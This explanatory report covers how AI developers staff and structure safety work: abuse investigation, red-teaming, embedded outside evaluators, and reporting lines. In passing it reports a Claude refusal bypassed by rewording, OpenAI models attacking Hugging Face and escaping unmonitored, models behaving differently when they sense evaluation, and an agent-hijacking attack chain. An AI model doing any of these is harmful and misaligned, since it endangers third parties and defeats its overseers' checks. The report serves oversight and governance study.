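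The dating apps also show why it is hard to apply the same rules to businesses that build on a model. The victims were customers of the studio, which was itself Anthropic's customer. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing or companionship app, and an investigator could not tell from any single conversation that people were paying to talk to someone they thought was real. To see the fraud, an investigator had to understand the whole business, including how it brought in real people for video calls.

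The account holder often isn't the person making the request. One reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom had Claude draft an entire grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Banning such an account cuts off every customer but doesn't identify any of them. A ban can also come too late. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a national phone-surveillance system for the state intelligence service. Anthropic's ban ended Claude's help with the software, but the system ran on local models and kept working.

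### Employees and contractors

Anthropic's child-safety job posting shows one way to divide this work. An analyst employed by the company writes the guidelines, handles ambiguous cases, and trains and checks the "review partners" who review the content. The term suggests outside firms, but Anthropic doesn't name them or say how much of the material they handle. The analyst also sees the material, and the company's cyber analysts review flagged accounts themselves.

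Contractors have also labelled the examples used to train classifiers. Time magazine's January 2023 investigation found that OpenAI had paid the outsourcing firm Sama for this work, to build a filter that would keep harmful material away from ChatGPT's users. Sama's employees in Kenya read and labelled passages describing child sexual abuse, torture and suicide, for take-home pay of about $1.32 to $2 an hour. Sama ended the contracts early, in February 2022. Anthropic's detection engineers now generate some of their training examples artificially. This may reduce the amount of real abuse that people have to label, but someone still needs to check that the examples are right.

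### The effects of distressing material

Anthropic tells child-safety applicants that they will regularly see sexual content involving minors, and that it offers wellness resources and support. It prefers candidates who have designed such support for reviewers. The cyber posting has a milder warning that the analyst "may be exposed" to violent or disturbing content.

Workers in the Time investigation described lasting psychological effects, and later research on content moderators gives some support to their accounts. *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being* (Spence et al., 2024) describes a survey in which moderators who saw distressing material more often reported more psychological distress and secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering. The link was weaker among moderators with supportive colleagues. Because the survey was taken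 at a single point in time, it can't prove that the material caused the distress, though the results are consistent with that.

The Guardian reported in December 2024 that a psychiatrist had diagnosed more than 140 former Facebook moderators in Kenya with post-traumatic stress disorder. The moderators were suing Meta and Sama, so they aren't representative of moderators in general. Both sets of evidence come from conventional content moderation. Chatbot reviewers may see less video and more text, but Time's account of the Kenyan labellers suggests that text alone can be harmful. The risk is probably highest for the partners who review abuse all day, and AI companies publish the least about them.

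### How far companies have automated the work

Software does the first sorting because there is too much traffic for people to read. Operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, for example, sent Claude almost 3 million exchanges a day at their peak, from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, to train their own models on its answers. Automation is also spreading to the later stages. Anthropic asks for cyber analysts with experience writing prompts for content review, which suggests that a language model does some of the reading. At OpenAI, a *Technical Abuse Investigator*'s duties include turning one-off findings into methods that need less manual effort. It is unclear how many accounts either company bans without a person looking at the case.

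Automated safeguards still miss serious abuse. Claude refused to write one report on suppressing unrest in China, but when the user reworded the request, it named ten private citizens for the authorities to target. In a related case, it helped across many sessions and nothing stopped it. The safeguards also did little to impede two projects involving venoms and toxins, because Anthropic had designed its biological classifier to keep known weapons from novices. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably judge a specialist's intentions from their technical questions, and that it is safest to offer such capabilities to trusted users whose identity and institution the company has checked. These checks would create more work for staff, at least at first, because someone has to decide whom to trust. In July 2026 Anthropic advertised for a *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Access Controls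 & Identity*.

Meta has gone further in automating product reviews. NPR reported in May 2025, based on internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of privacy and societal risks. Previously, human reviewers had to approve most changes to its apps. Under the new system, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new and complex issues, but the documents showed that it was considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

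In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation and told staff that automation had reduced the need for manual reviews. Automated review probably works well for routine changes, where the risks are familiar and a consistent answer is useful. It is weaker when the product team hasn't noticed a risk, because the system relies on the team's own answers. Anthropic's product-risk job includes anticipating unintended consequences, which means asking about problems that aren't yet on any form.

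## What do red-teamers do, and how does their work differ from the other two jobs?

Red-teamers look for failures that a company's tests and rules don't yet cover. When they find one, they write down how it happened so that someone else can fix it.

Companies use the term "red-teaming" loosely. A company could say it had red-teamed a model after one afternoon of asking it awkward questions or after months of expert work. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed industry cases and the research literature and found no agreement on what AI red-teaming includes or how it relates to the older practice in computer security. They found the term useful as a broad label but warned that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater".

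### From choosing a target to testing the fix

One of the most detailed accounts of the job comes from Microsoft, which set up its AI Red Team in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws eight lessons and five case studies from more than 80 of the team's operations between 2021 and October 2024. The team was writing about its own work and chose the examples, so the paper is better evidence of how red-teamers work than of how many failures they catch.

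The team starts by asking what damage a system could do in the real world, then works backwards to the ways someone could cause it. The answer depends partly on what the model can do, so a small model with only basic knowledge of chemical weapons may not need a test for that risk. It also depends on what people will use the model for, since a mistake in summarising patient records could do far more harm than a mistake in a short story.

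Next, the testers decide what kind of user to imitate, malicious or not. In some operations they played distressed users, including one who had lost a loved one and one who intended self-harm, and studied how a chatbot responded over many messages. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when an innocent user comes across it by accident than when an attacker extracts it, although most safety research assumes an attacker.

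Red teams choose testers to suit what they are testing. A language model can judge whether an answer contains hate speech, but it is less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity or weapons, so Microsoft's team has brought in specialists to assess answers it couldn't evaluate itself. The team also tested the Phi-3.5 family of models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, and found that safety training given only in English carried over surprisingly well to the other languages. It didn't establish whether the training would carry over as well to languages with much less training data.

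When Microsoft's testers find a failure, they record the system, the person they imitated, the steps they took, the weakness and the likely impact. Testers may need to repeat an attempt many times, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. To check an image generator for gender bias, for example, Microsoft's testers described people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without giving their gender, ran each description 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand.

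Conventional security flaws are usually the easiest failures to rate because someone can normally reproduce them, explain them and say how serious they are. In one video-processing product, for example, the team found an outdated component that could have given an attacker access to internal resources. When a model gives a seemingly harmful answer, testers may not know why it did so or how often it would do so again, and people may disagree about whether the answer is harmful. Red-teamers therefore need a detailed written policy to rate answers consistently, so they depend partly on the people who write it.

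Ratings can also change as testers learn more. In July 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new vulnerabilities but at first thought an attacker couldn't use them. It later found that combining them with an attack on the AI agent itself made them dangerous. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let a sophisticated attacker impersonate the user on other websites. A team that knew only about AI, or only about ordinary software, could easily have missed it.

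Microsoft's red-teamers hand their findings to the product teams, which have the staff and budget to develop fixes, rather than fixing the problems themselves. In the video case, the people running the product updated the old component and isolated it from the network. Red-teamers then need to test again, because a fix can introduce a new weakness. Microsoft went through several rounds of testing and fixing on its Phi-3 models. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't expect this work ever to be complete, and they aim to make a successful attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker.

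### Who does the testing

Permanent internal teams, such as Microsoft's red team and Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, know the company's systems and are still there to test fixes. But they may share their colleagues' assumptions about how people will use a product, and their employer controls what they can publish.

Companies also hire subject experts for a single launch, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o. A virologist or an election law specialist can recognise a dangerous answer that a security engineer would overlook. But these experts usually leave before anyone knows how the released model behaves, so employees have to follow up on their findings.

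A paid crowd has less expertise but many more people, so it is suited to finding failures that ordinary users might run into. In a bounty programme, the company publishes a target and pays outsiders only for the valid flaws they report. Testers can spend weeks on a problem and earn nothing.

Third-party evaluators are separate organisations that test a company's models or check its safety claims. OpenAI told a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that it had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model and the final release candidates. It said it had worked with the US and UK government institutes and with three independent labs, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. OpenAI describes this work as open-ended, with the outside teams using their own methods. For GPT-5, the subjects included deception, laboratory planning and offensive cybersecurity. Competitors can also do this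 work, as in summer 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models.

Some evaluators review the company's reasoning without attacking the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes assessments that use independent methods from those that check whether the developer's own work supports its conclusions. METR (2026) did the second kind in its May review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which covered the danger from automated AI research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about model use, and METR thought the sample size and question wording made the results weak evidence. An internal red-teamer could have made the same criticism, but would probably have needed the company's permission to publish it.

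Outside evaluators accept restrictions in return for access. METR (2026) sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality, and the strictest keeps information from most of its staff. This protects the AI company's secrets but limits how much colleagues can check each other's work.

### How much of the testing is automated

Microsoft's team had too many products to test by hand, so it built PyRIT, a free toolkit that can generate variations on a prompt, run attacks and score the answers. The team automated part of its previously manual testing, but people still set the priorities, designed attacks on whole systems and defined new categories of harm.

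AI agents now do some of this more creative work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in late 2026, describes agents that try to get other models to misbehave. OpenAI uses them alongside fixed tests and observations of real use. The share of red-teaming that agents now do is unclear.

Fixed tests become less informative as models get better at spotting artificial details. OpenAI studied models that often reason about how they are being evaluated, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This surprised the company, which had expected models to behave better when they knew they were being tested. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though they gave the wrong rate of misbehaviour. Checking test results against real use becomes a larger part of a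 red-teamer's job as agents take over the routine attacks.

Automated analysis can be unreliable too. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated OpenAI's July 2026 breach of Hugging Face and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents because there was so much material. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

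Anthropic has used Claude to review the company's assessment of Claude models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the review took 24 minutes. Claude pointed out its conflict of interest and called the assessment largely faithful, but criticised one section as more reassuring than the evidence justified. Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair. A fast reviewer that finds real problems is useful, but a model may share blind spots with the models it reviews.

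Automation could also spare people some unpleasant work. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that red-teamers may see a disproportionate amount of disturbing material, and say that employers should let them step away when they need to and provide mental health support. The strain may differ from a content moderator's, because a tester who plays a suicidal user has to write half of the conversation rather than only read it. Those conversations are also among the hardest to automate, since Microsoft's team believes only people can judge the full emotional effect of a reply.

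### Evaluators inside the company

In autumn 2026, the two best-known developers began to admit a new kind of outsider, the embedded evaluator, who works inside the developer with access to its internal systems but is employed by an independent organisation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to the idea on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that evaluators would have ongoing, "employee-like" access. They would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, although bank supervisors have legal powers and Anthropic's evaluators are there by agreement.

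Sam Altman responded that employee-like access was a good idea and that OpenAI would provide it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

OpenAI had already run a small trial. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits, each sent one researcher to test how well OpenAI monitored its AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site, and the devices it lent them never left the building. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators couldn't disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

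Anthropic announced its first full arrangement, with the outside evaluator METR, on 15 October. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's findings but can't veto them, and METR may object to redactions publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

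Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom. It is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological risk, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

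These evaluators need to be independent as well as skilled. Anthropic requires that they hold no shares in it and don't depend on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR also keeps the embedded team's work from colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR takes no funding from AI companies and relies on individual donors, foundations and public bodies. But Anthropic chose its own evaluators, and an organisation that hopes to be invited back may be reluctant to offend the company.

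OpenAI took longer. On 9 October it said it was still finalising contracts, according to The Financial Express. It said this while defending its dismissal of three safety researchers, one of whom had dealt with outside evaluators. On 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes the terms at length.

Apollo Research has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and the two organisations plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027. Goodfire will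 study what happens inside models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an inspector's.

OpenAI is giving these assessors more access than outside testers usually get, including to unreleased models and training data, but much less than employees have. Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale told NPR that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which could discourage an employee with a serious concern from coming forward.

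Apollo's right to publish also has limits. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, but can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned in conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal affects its conclusions.

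OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. That is a reasonable defence of a first attempt, but Altman had promised employee-like access, and the November terms don't provide it. None of the four assessments is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is central to the job as Amodei described it. METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes much closer to that description.

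In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed including embedded evaluators in legislation. A law could stop a company from ending the arrangement when it became inconvenient, but legislators would still have to decide who selects the evaluators and what they may publish.

### One biological question, three jobs

Before launching a model, a company might want to know whether the model could help someone with basic scientific training produce a dangerous virus. Preparedness staff, red-teamers and trust-and-safety staff would all work on this but ask different questions.

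The preparedness staff ask whether the model is capable of giving such help. They test a version that rarely refuses, perhaps with the VCT, the virology test that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview. The test covers problems in complicated laboratory procedures. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. If the model does much better, it may provide knowledge that a novice would struggle to find elsewhere. The staff might then run an uplift trial to see whether people can use that knowledge. If they concluded that the model had probably crossed the company's threshold, they would report this to senior colleagues and perhaps recommend a classifier to block dangerous requests.

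The red-teamers test the version customers will use, with the classifier switched on. They already know the model has the knowledge, so they test whether someone could still get at it. A virologist on the team judges whether each answer would help, because a model can produce something that looks alarming but is useless in a laboratory. Suppose they find two ways past the safeguards, one that works almost every time and one that works once in 50 attempts. They record both, give the first a higher severity rating and pass the details to the engineers. After the engineers make their changes, the red-teamers try again. If they fail, the company has learned only that this team couldn't get through in the time it had.

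Trust-and-safety staff study how real people use the model. Before launch, they write a rule that separates prohibited work from ordinary vaccine research. A month after launch, the classifier blocks a series of questions from one account. An analyst must decide whether the user is a legitimate scientist, a curious student or someone who means harm. The analyst then leaves the account alone, bans it or passes the case to an investigator, as happened with the chikungunya request.

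| | Preparedness | Red team | Trust and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Question** | Could the model help a novice produce a dangerous virus? | Can someone get that help despite the safeguards? | Is anyone trying to get it, and what should the company do about them? |
| **When they work** | During training and before release, and again when the model's abilities change | Mostly before release, and again after each fix | Before launch on rules and detectors, then for as long as the product is available |
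| **What they produce** | Capability results, a judgement about the threshold and recommended safeguards | A record of each failure, with the steps to reproduce it and a severity rating | Usage rules, decisions on accounts and reports on organised misuse |
| **Who receives it** | Internal safety committee and senior executives | Engineers and product teams, and preparedness staff for the release evidence | Users, engineers and policy colleagues, and sometimes the authorities |
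| **What they can decide alone** | How to run a test and what they think the result means | What to attack within the agreed scope and how serious a failure is | Whether to restrict or ban an account under existing rules |

The three groups could reach different conclusions without any of them being wrong. The model might be able to give dangerous help, the safeguards might withstand every attack the red-teamers try, and a user might still get past them after launch. An early mistake by preparedness staff is harder to recover from. If they wrongly conclude that the model can't help a novice, the company may never build the classifier. The red-teamers would then have no biological safeguard to test, and the analysts might never see the conversations that would reveal the mistake.

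## Whom do safety staff report to?

At several frontier developers, safety staff report to an executive who also runs research. That executive sets their priorities, allocates staff and computing power, and has a say in promotions. Under this arrangement, a preparedness researcher may hear about a new model early enough to influence it, but may also have to give bad news to someone who wants the model finished.

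Companies rarely publish organisation charts, so outsiders learn about reporting lines from announcements, job titles and leaked memos. Much of this information is old or incomplete, particularly for companies other than OpenAI.

### Reporting lines at five companies

OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, in July 2026. Chief research officer Mark Chen announced this in a staff memo seen by Wired, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Saachi Jain, who became interim head of safety systems, reports to Glaese. OpenAI said in August that the leaders for its three main areas of severe risk report to Jain.

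The top of the reporting chain is less certain. A personal newsletter, *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, names Chen as Glaese's manager, which is plausible because Chen announced her new role. He was still in charge of research in November, when OpenAI moved its robotics researchers under him, as Ryan reported in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*. If the newsletter is right, OpenAI's lead on biological risk is three levels below the executive who runs research.

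Outside this chain, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may also review staff's judgements about a model's risks, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee those judgements, OpenAI wrote in November. Sandhini Agarwal, who led the advisory group in April 2025, left the company in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). It is unclear who leads the group now.

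Anthropic has also combined research and safety in one senior job. In October 2024 it made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, the Responsible Scaling Officer, in charge of carrying out its safety framework. TechCrunch had reported in May 2024 that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who had just left OpenAI, would work under Kaplan. The Frontier Red Team is in a different part of the company. Anthropic announced in March 2026 that the team would join the Anthropic Institute, a research group under another co-founder, Jack Clark, the new head of public benefit. It is unclear which executive the Safeguards organisation reports to.

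At Google DeepMind, staff wrote in August 2024 that Anca Dragan led AI safety and alignment. They named Shane Legg, a co-founder and the chief AGI scientist, as "executive sponsor" of the work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. A sponsor usually supports a team among senior leaders without managing it, so the title doesn't show whom Dragan reports to. Google DeepMind also has two review councils. In April 2025 it said that Legg led the council on AGI safety and that chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim, who doesn't run research, co-chaired the council on responsibility and safety.

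Meta appears to divide safety work between compliance and model development. In October 2025 Business Insider reported that Michel Protti, the chief privacy and compliance officer for product, had told the risk organisation about its job cuts, which suggests that it reported to him. Meta's alignment researchers work in Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds its models, which is led by chief AI officer Alexandr Wang. They probably report to him, but the managers in between are unknown.

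According to *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026), co-founder Jimmy Ba led both research and safety at xAI until he announced his departure on 10 February 2026. Elon Musk had just merged xAI with SpaceX, and half of xAI's 12 founders had left. Who took over safety from Ba is unknown.

| Company | Safety work | Executive responsible | Also responsible for | Date and basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Safety teams | Mia Glaese | Research | July 2026, press-reported |
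| | Cyber, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement risks | Saachi Jain | Other safety systems work | August 2026, company-stated |
| **Anthropic** | Safety framework | Jared Kaplan | Research | October 2024, company-stated |
| | Frontier Red Team | Jack Clark | Research on AI's social and economic effects | March 2026, company-stated |
| | Safeguards | Unknown | Unknown | |
| **Google DeepMind** | AI safety and alignment | Anca Dragan; her manager is unknown | Unknown | August 2024, stated by staff |
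| **Meta** | Product risk reviews | Probably Michel Protti | Privacy and compliance | October 2025, inferred from press reports |
| | Alignment research | Probably Alexandr Wang | Model development | 2026, inferred from his role |
| **xAI** | Safety | Jimmy Ba until February 2026, then unknown | Research | February 2026, press-reported |

Trust and safety is the hardest of the three jobs to place in a company's reporting structure. For example, OpenAI employs some of its misuse investigators in its security department, and it is unclear whether Chen's memo changed whom they report to.

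### OpenAI's reorganisations from 2024 to July 2026

OpenAI's Superalignment team had an unusually senior leader in Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Sutskever and his co-leader, Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. The company told Bloomberg it was integrating the group more deeply across its research.

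Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* cites a later Fortune report that the team never received the computing power it was promised. If so, even the chief scientist couldn't secure the team's resources, and a place near the top of the company doesn't guarantee support.

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the rest of the world were for AGI. Its head, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, and OpenAI split up the team. Brundage wrote that its economists would move under the new chief economist, that other staff would join various teams, and that he was helping to transfer some projects to a new group called Mission Alignment.

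Sam Altman had announced the Mission Alignment team a month earlier, led by Joshua Achiam, to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI later disbanded that team too, moving its seven employees to other teams and making Achiam "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Çıtak (2026), in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*, dates the change to Wednesday 11 February 2026, but Platformer reported that it happened "in recent weeks", so that date may only be when the news came out.

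OpenAI's Superalignment team did technical research, while its Mission Alignment team was much smaller and had a broader purpose, although Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left* suggests that Mission Alignment was Superalignment's successor. Closing Mission Alignment probably had little effect on how OpenAI tested its models.

The July 2026 change affected that testing directly. Johannes Heidecke had joined OpenAI as a safety analyst in 2021 and had run safety systems since 2024. His work covered model alignment and evaluations of dangerous capabilities, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. Wired reported on 10 July that he was leaving after a reorganisation that merged safety and research under Glaese. Glaese had been a vice president of research and head of alignment, so safety staff moved under someone who knew their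 field but had worked in research at the company.

According to Stan, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. News of the merger came before OpenAI discovered, later in July, that its models had attacked Hugging Face, so the merger was not a response to the attack. Axios cites a Wired report that the alignment teams for OpenAI's most powerful models were still in a "messy reorganization" when the company found out.

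### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI denied the Financial Times' August report that it had disbanded the Preparedness team. It gave the same statement to The Next Web and to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat, which published it in *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The Next Web, which had repeated the Financial Times' account, added the denial to its article and admitted it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. At that point the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

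Both sides agree that the work continues under senior staff who each cover a separate subject, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team. The Next Web found no sign that anyone had lost their job. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* refers to "staff cuts", but it was summarising the Financial Times, so its wording is weak evidence of redundancies.

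Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, did not call the reorganisation a closure and defended it by saying it would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

*OpenAI Disbands Its Third Safety Team in Two Years* (Fame Systems, 2026) says that Dylan Scandinaro, the head of Preparedness, would now concentrate on the safety of AI that improves itself. Fame Systems is a small IT company's website that relies on other outlets, so this needs better confirmation. If it is true, it fits both accounts, because Scandinaro could be one of the three leaders under Jain while nobody below her would be in charge of preparedness as a whole.

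This matters most for risks that cross subjects. Suppose a model falls slightly below the thresholds for both biology and cybersecurity. A specialist in each area could correctly conclude that their own area needs no extra precautions. A head of Preparedness would be expected to ask whether someone could use the model to break into a laboratory's systems and then get its help with what they found. The Next Web's original article argued that no single team now had a full view of the risks. OpenAI could reply that Jain does, but she also manages other safety work.

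### Should safety be part of research?

Mark Chen's argument for integration is that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. He wrote in his memo that safety work had become harder to coordinate because OpenAI was training models much faster and had cut the time between releases.

A separate safety team can easily hear about a problem too late. If researchers plan to train a model on thousands of hacking exercises, for example, a preparedness specialist in the same department might learn of it before training starts. The specialist could then prepare a harder test, ask for a stronger sandbox or suggest leaving out some of the exercises. Once the model is finished, the main options left are to add filters, restrict access or delay the release, all of which annoy the people waiting for the model. Safety staff also need researchers'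 help to run the newest models, and that help is easier to get from colleagues who share their manager.

The argument for independence is that a manager judged on whether models come out on time has a reason to want reassuring safety results. That manager can influence the results without ordering anyone to change a finding, for example by allowing two weeks for a test that needs six, assigning the best engineers elsewhere, or asking for more evidence only when a result looks bad. Staff who hope for promotion may also learn which conclusions their manager welcomes. The faster training and shorter release cycles that Chen gives as reasons for integration make this worse, because they put more pressure on whoever is responsible for both research and safety.

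After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, the official investigation found that NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme they were supposed to check. It recommended that the safety office at NASA's headquarters have its own funding and direct authority over the programme's safety organisation. The shuttle had decades of engineering records, but AI safety staff are often still working out how to test a new model, so they may have more to lose by working apart from the people who built it.

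OpenAI's record since July 2026 doesn't settle the argument. The company has paused internal training and held back GPT‑6.1 Astra since the merger, so a company whose safety staff report through research can evidently still delay a model. But OpenAI did this after a public and embarrassing attack by its own models, when it would probably have become more cautious under any structure. Gizmodo notes that there is no direct evidence that OpenAI reorganised to weaken safety checks, and that a young industry may have good reasons to keep moving them around.

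Frequent changes of management are a problem whichever side is right, because each new manager has to learn which warnings to take seriously. A preparedness researcher who worked at OpenAI from early 2024 to August 2026 would have seen the team's leadership change at least twice and the safety organisation above it change as well.

### Three lines of defence

Banks and other large companies often use the three-lines-of-defence model to get some of the benefits of both arrangements. The first line is the people who run the business, who are responsible for controlling the risks they create. The second line is risk and compliance specialists, who advise the first line, set standards and challenge decisions that look unsafe. The third line is internal auditors, who check whether everyone else's controls work, and report to the board.

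Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, applied the model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). He argued that it could help them find risks that nobody was responsible for, make their precautions more effective and help the board oversee management. OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its list of tracked risks shows how a gap in responsibility can arise. A risk department with a complete list of who was responsible for each risk would have had to ask who was still studying persuasion.

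Safety jobs at AI companies don't fit neatly into a division between people who control risks and people who check their work. An engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and a trust-and-safety analyst who bans an account both control risks directly. A preparedness researcher who measures whether the model has crossed a threshold is checking other people's work, but may also help design the safeguards. If they later judge whether those safeguards are good enough, they are partly judging their own work. The distinction blurs further if preparedness reports to the head of research, because the checkers then have the same boss as the people they check.

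The model has a mixed record in banking, where it was common before and after the 2008 financial crisis. Arndorfer and Minto, in a 2015 paper for the Bank for International Settlements, listed several weaknesses. Operational staff had incentives to take risks, risk specialists often lacked real independence, and specialists and auditors sometimes knew too little about the business to challenge it. All three problems could occur at an AI company, and the lack of knowledge might be worse there, since few people outside the research teams understand how the newest AI models behave.

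### The case for internal auditors

Schuett argued separately for the third line in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, first published in 2023. He proposed a permanent team that would assess a company's risk management and report directly to the board. The team would be independent of senior management, so neither a head of research nor a head of safety could tell it what to conclude.

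Such a team would check whether the process for running capability evaluations worked, rather than repeat the evaluations. An auditor might choose five recent models and check whether staff had tested each one when the safety framework required it, whether anyone had changed a threshold after seeing the score, and whether the summary sent to executives matched the original results. The auditor could also compare a company's monitoring policy with the systems it actually monitored. OpenAI had no monitoring running on the model that escaped in July 2026. An audit might have found that gap if the auditors had thought to look at models still in testing.

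Board members often depend on executives for information about the risks those executives are taking. Schuett also expected an internal auditor to give the board a second source. Employees who don't want to raise concerns through their managers could take them to the auditor.

He acknowledged that audits slow people down and cost money, and that there is little empirical evidence that they produce the benefits he described. He also acknowledged that their value depends on whether the auditors are able and willing to find problems. Someone trained to check accounts may spot a missing signature but miss a poorly designed virology test. A company could hire researchers instead, but they would have to judge the work of former colleagues, and perhaps of future managers.

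Auditors also rely on the board to act. If directors ignore a critical report, or never ask for the evidence behind a reassuring one, the auditors' independence from the chief executive achieves little. METR's evaluators embedded at Anthropic do some of the same work and can publish their findings, subject to limited redactions. That puts pressure on the company without relying on its directors. An internal audit team, however, could be permanent and see confidential material that the company withholds from outsiders.

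### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits its signatories to a version of this model. The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and covers what the EU calls systemic risks, including help with biological weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

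Signatories must define who is responsible for four tasks:

- overseeing how the company manages severe risks;
- managing the risks themselves, including the response to serious incidents;
- supporting and monitoring that work;
- giving the board, or another suitable independent body, assurance that it is adequate.

The Code lets each company assign these tasks to suit its structure, but it also describes an arrangement that regulators will presume to be sufficient. Under that arrangement, a board committee or an independent body oversees risk management. The executives who run research and product development manage the risks their own work creates, and assign more specific responsibilities to the managers below them. Someone such as a head of internal audit provides the assurance.

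A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, is responsible for supporting and monitoring the work, which includes carrying out risk assessments. Under the presumed arrangement, that executive must not also be responsible for research, product development or other core business that could create the risk. The Code therefore accepts Chen's argument that researchers should be responsible for safety, but it also calls for a senior person outside research to check on them.

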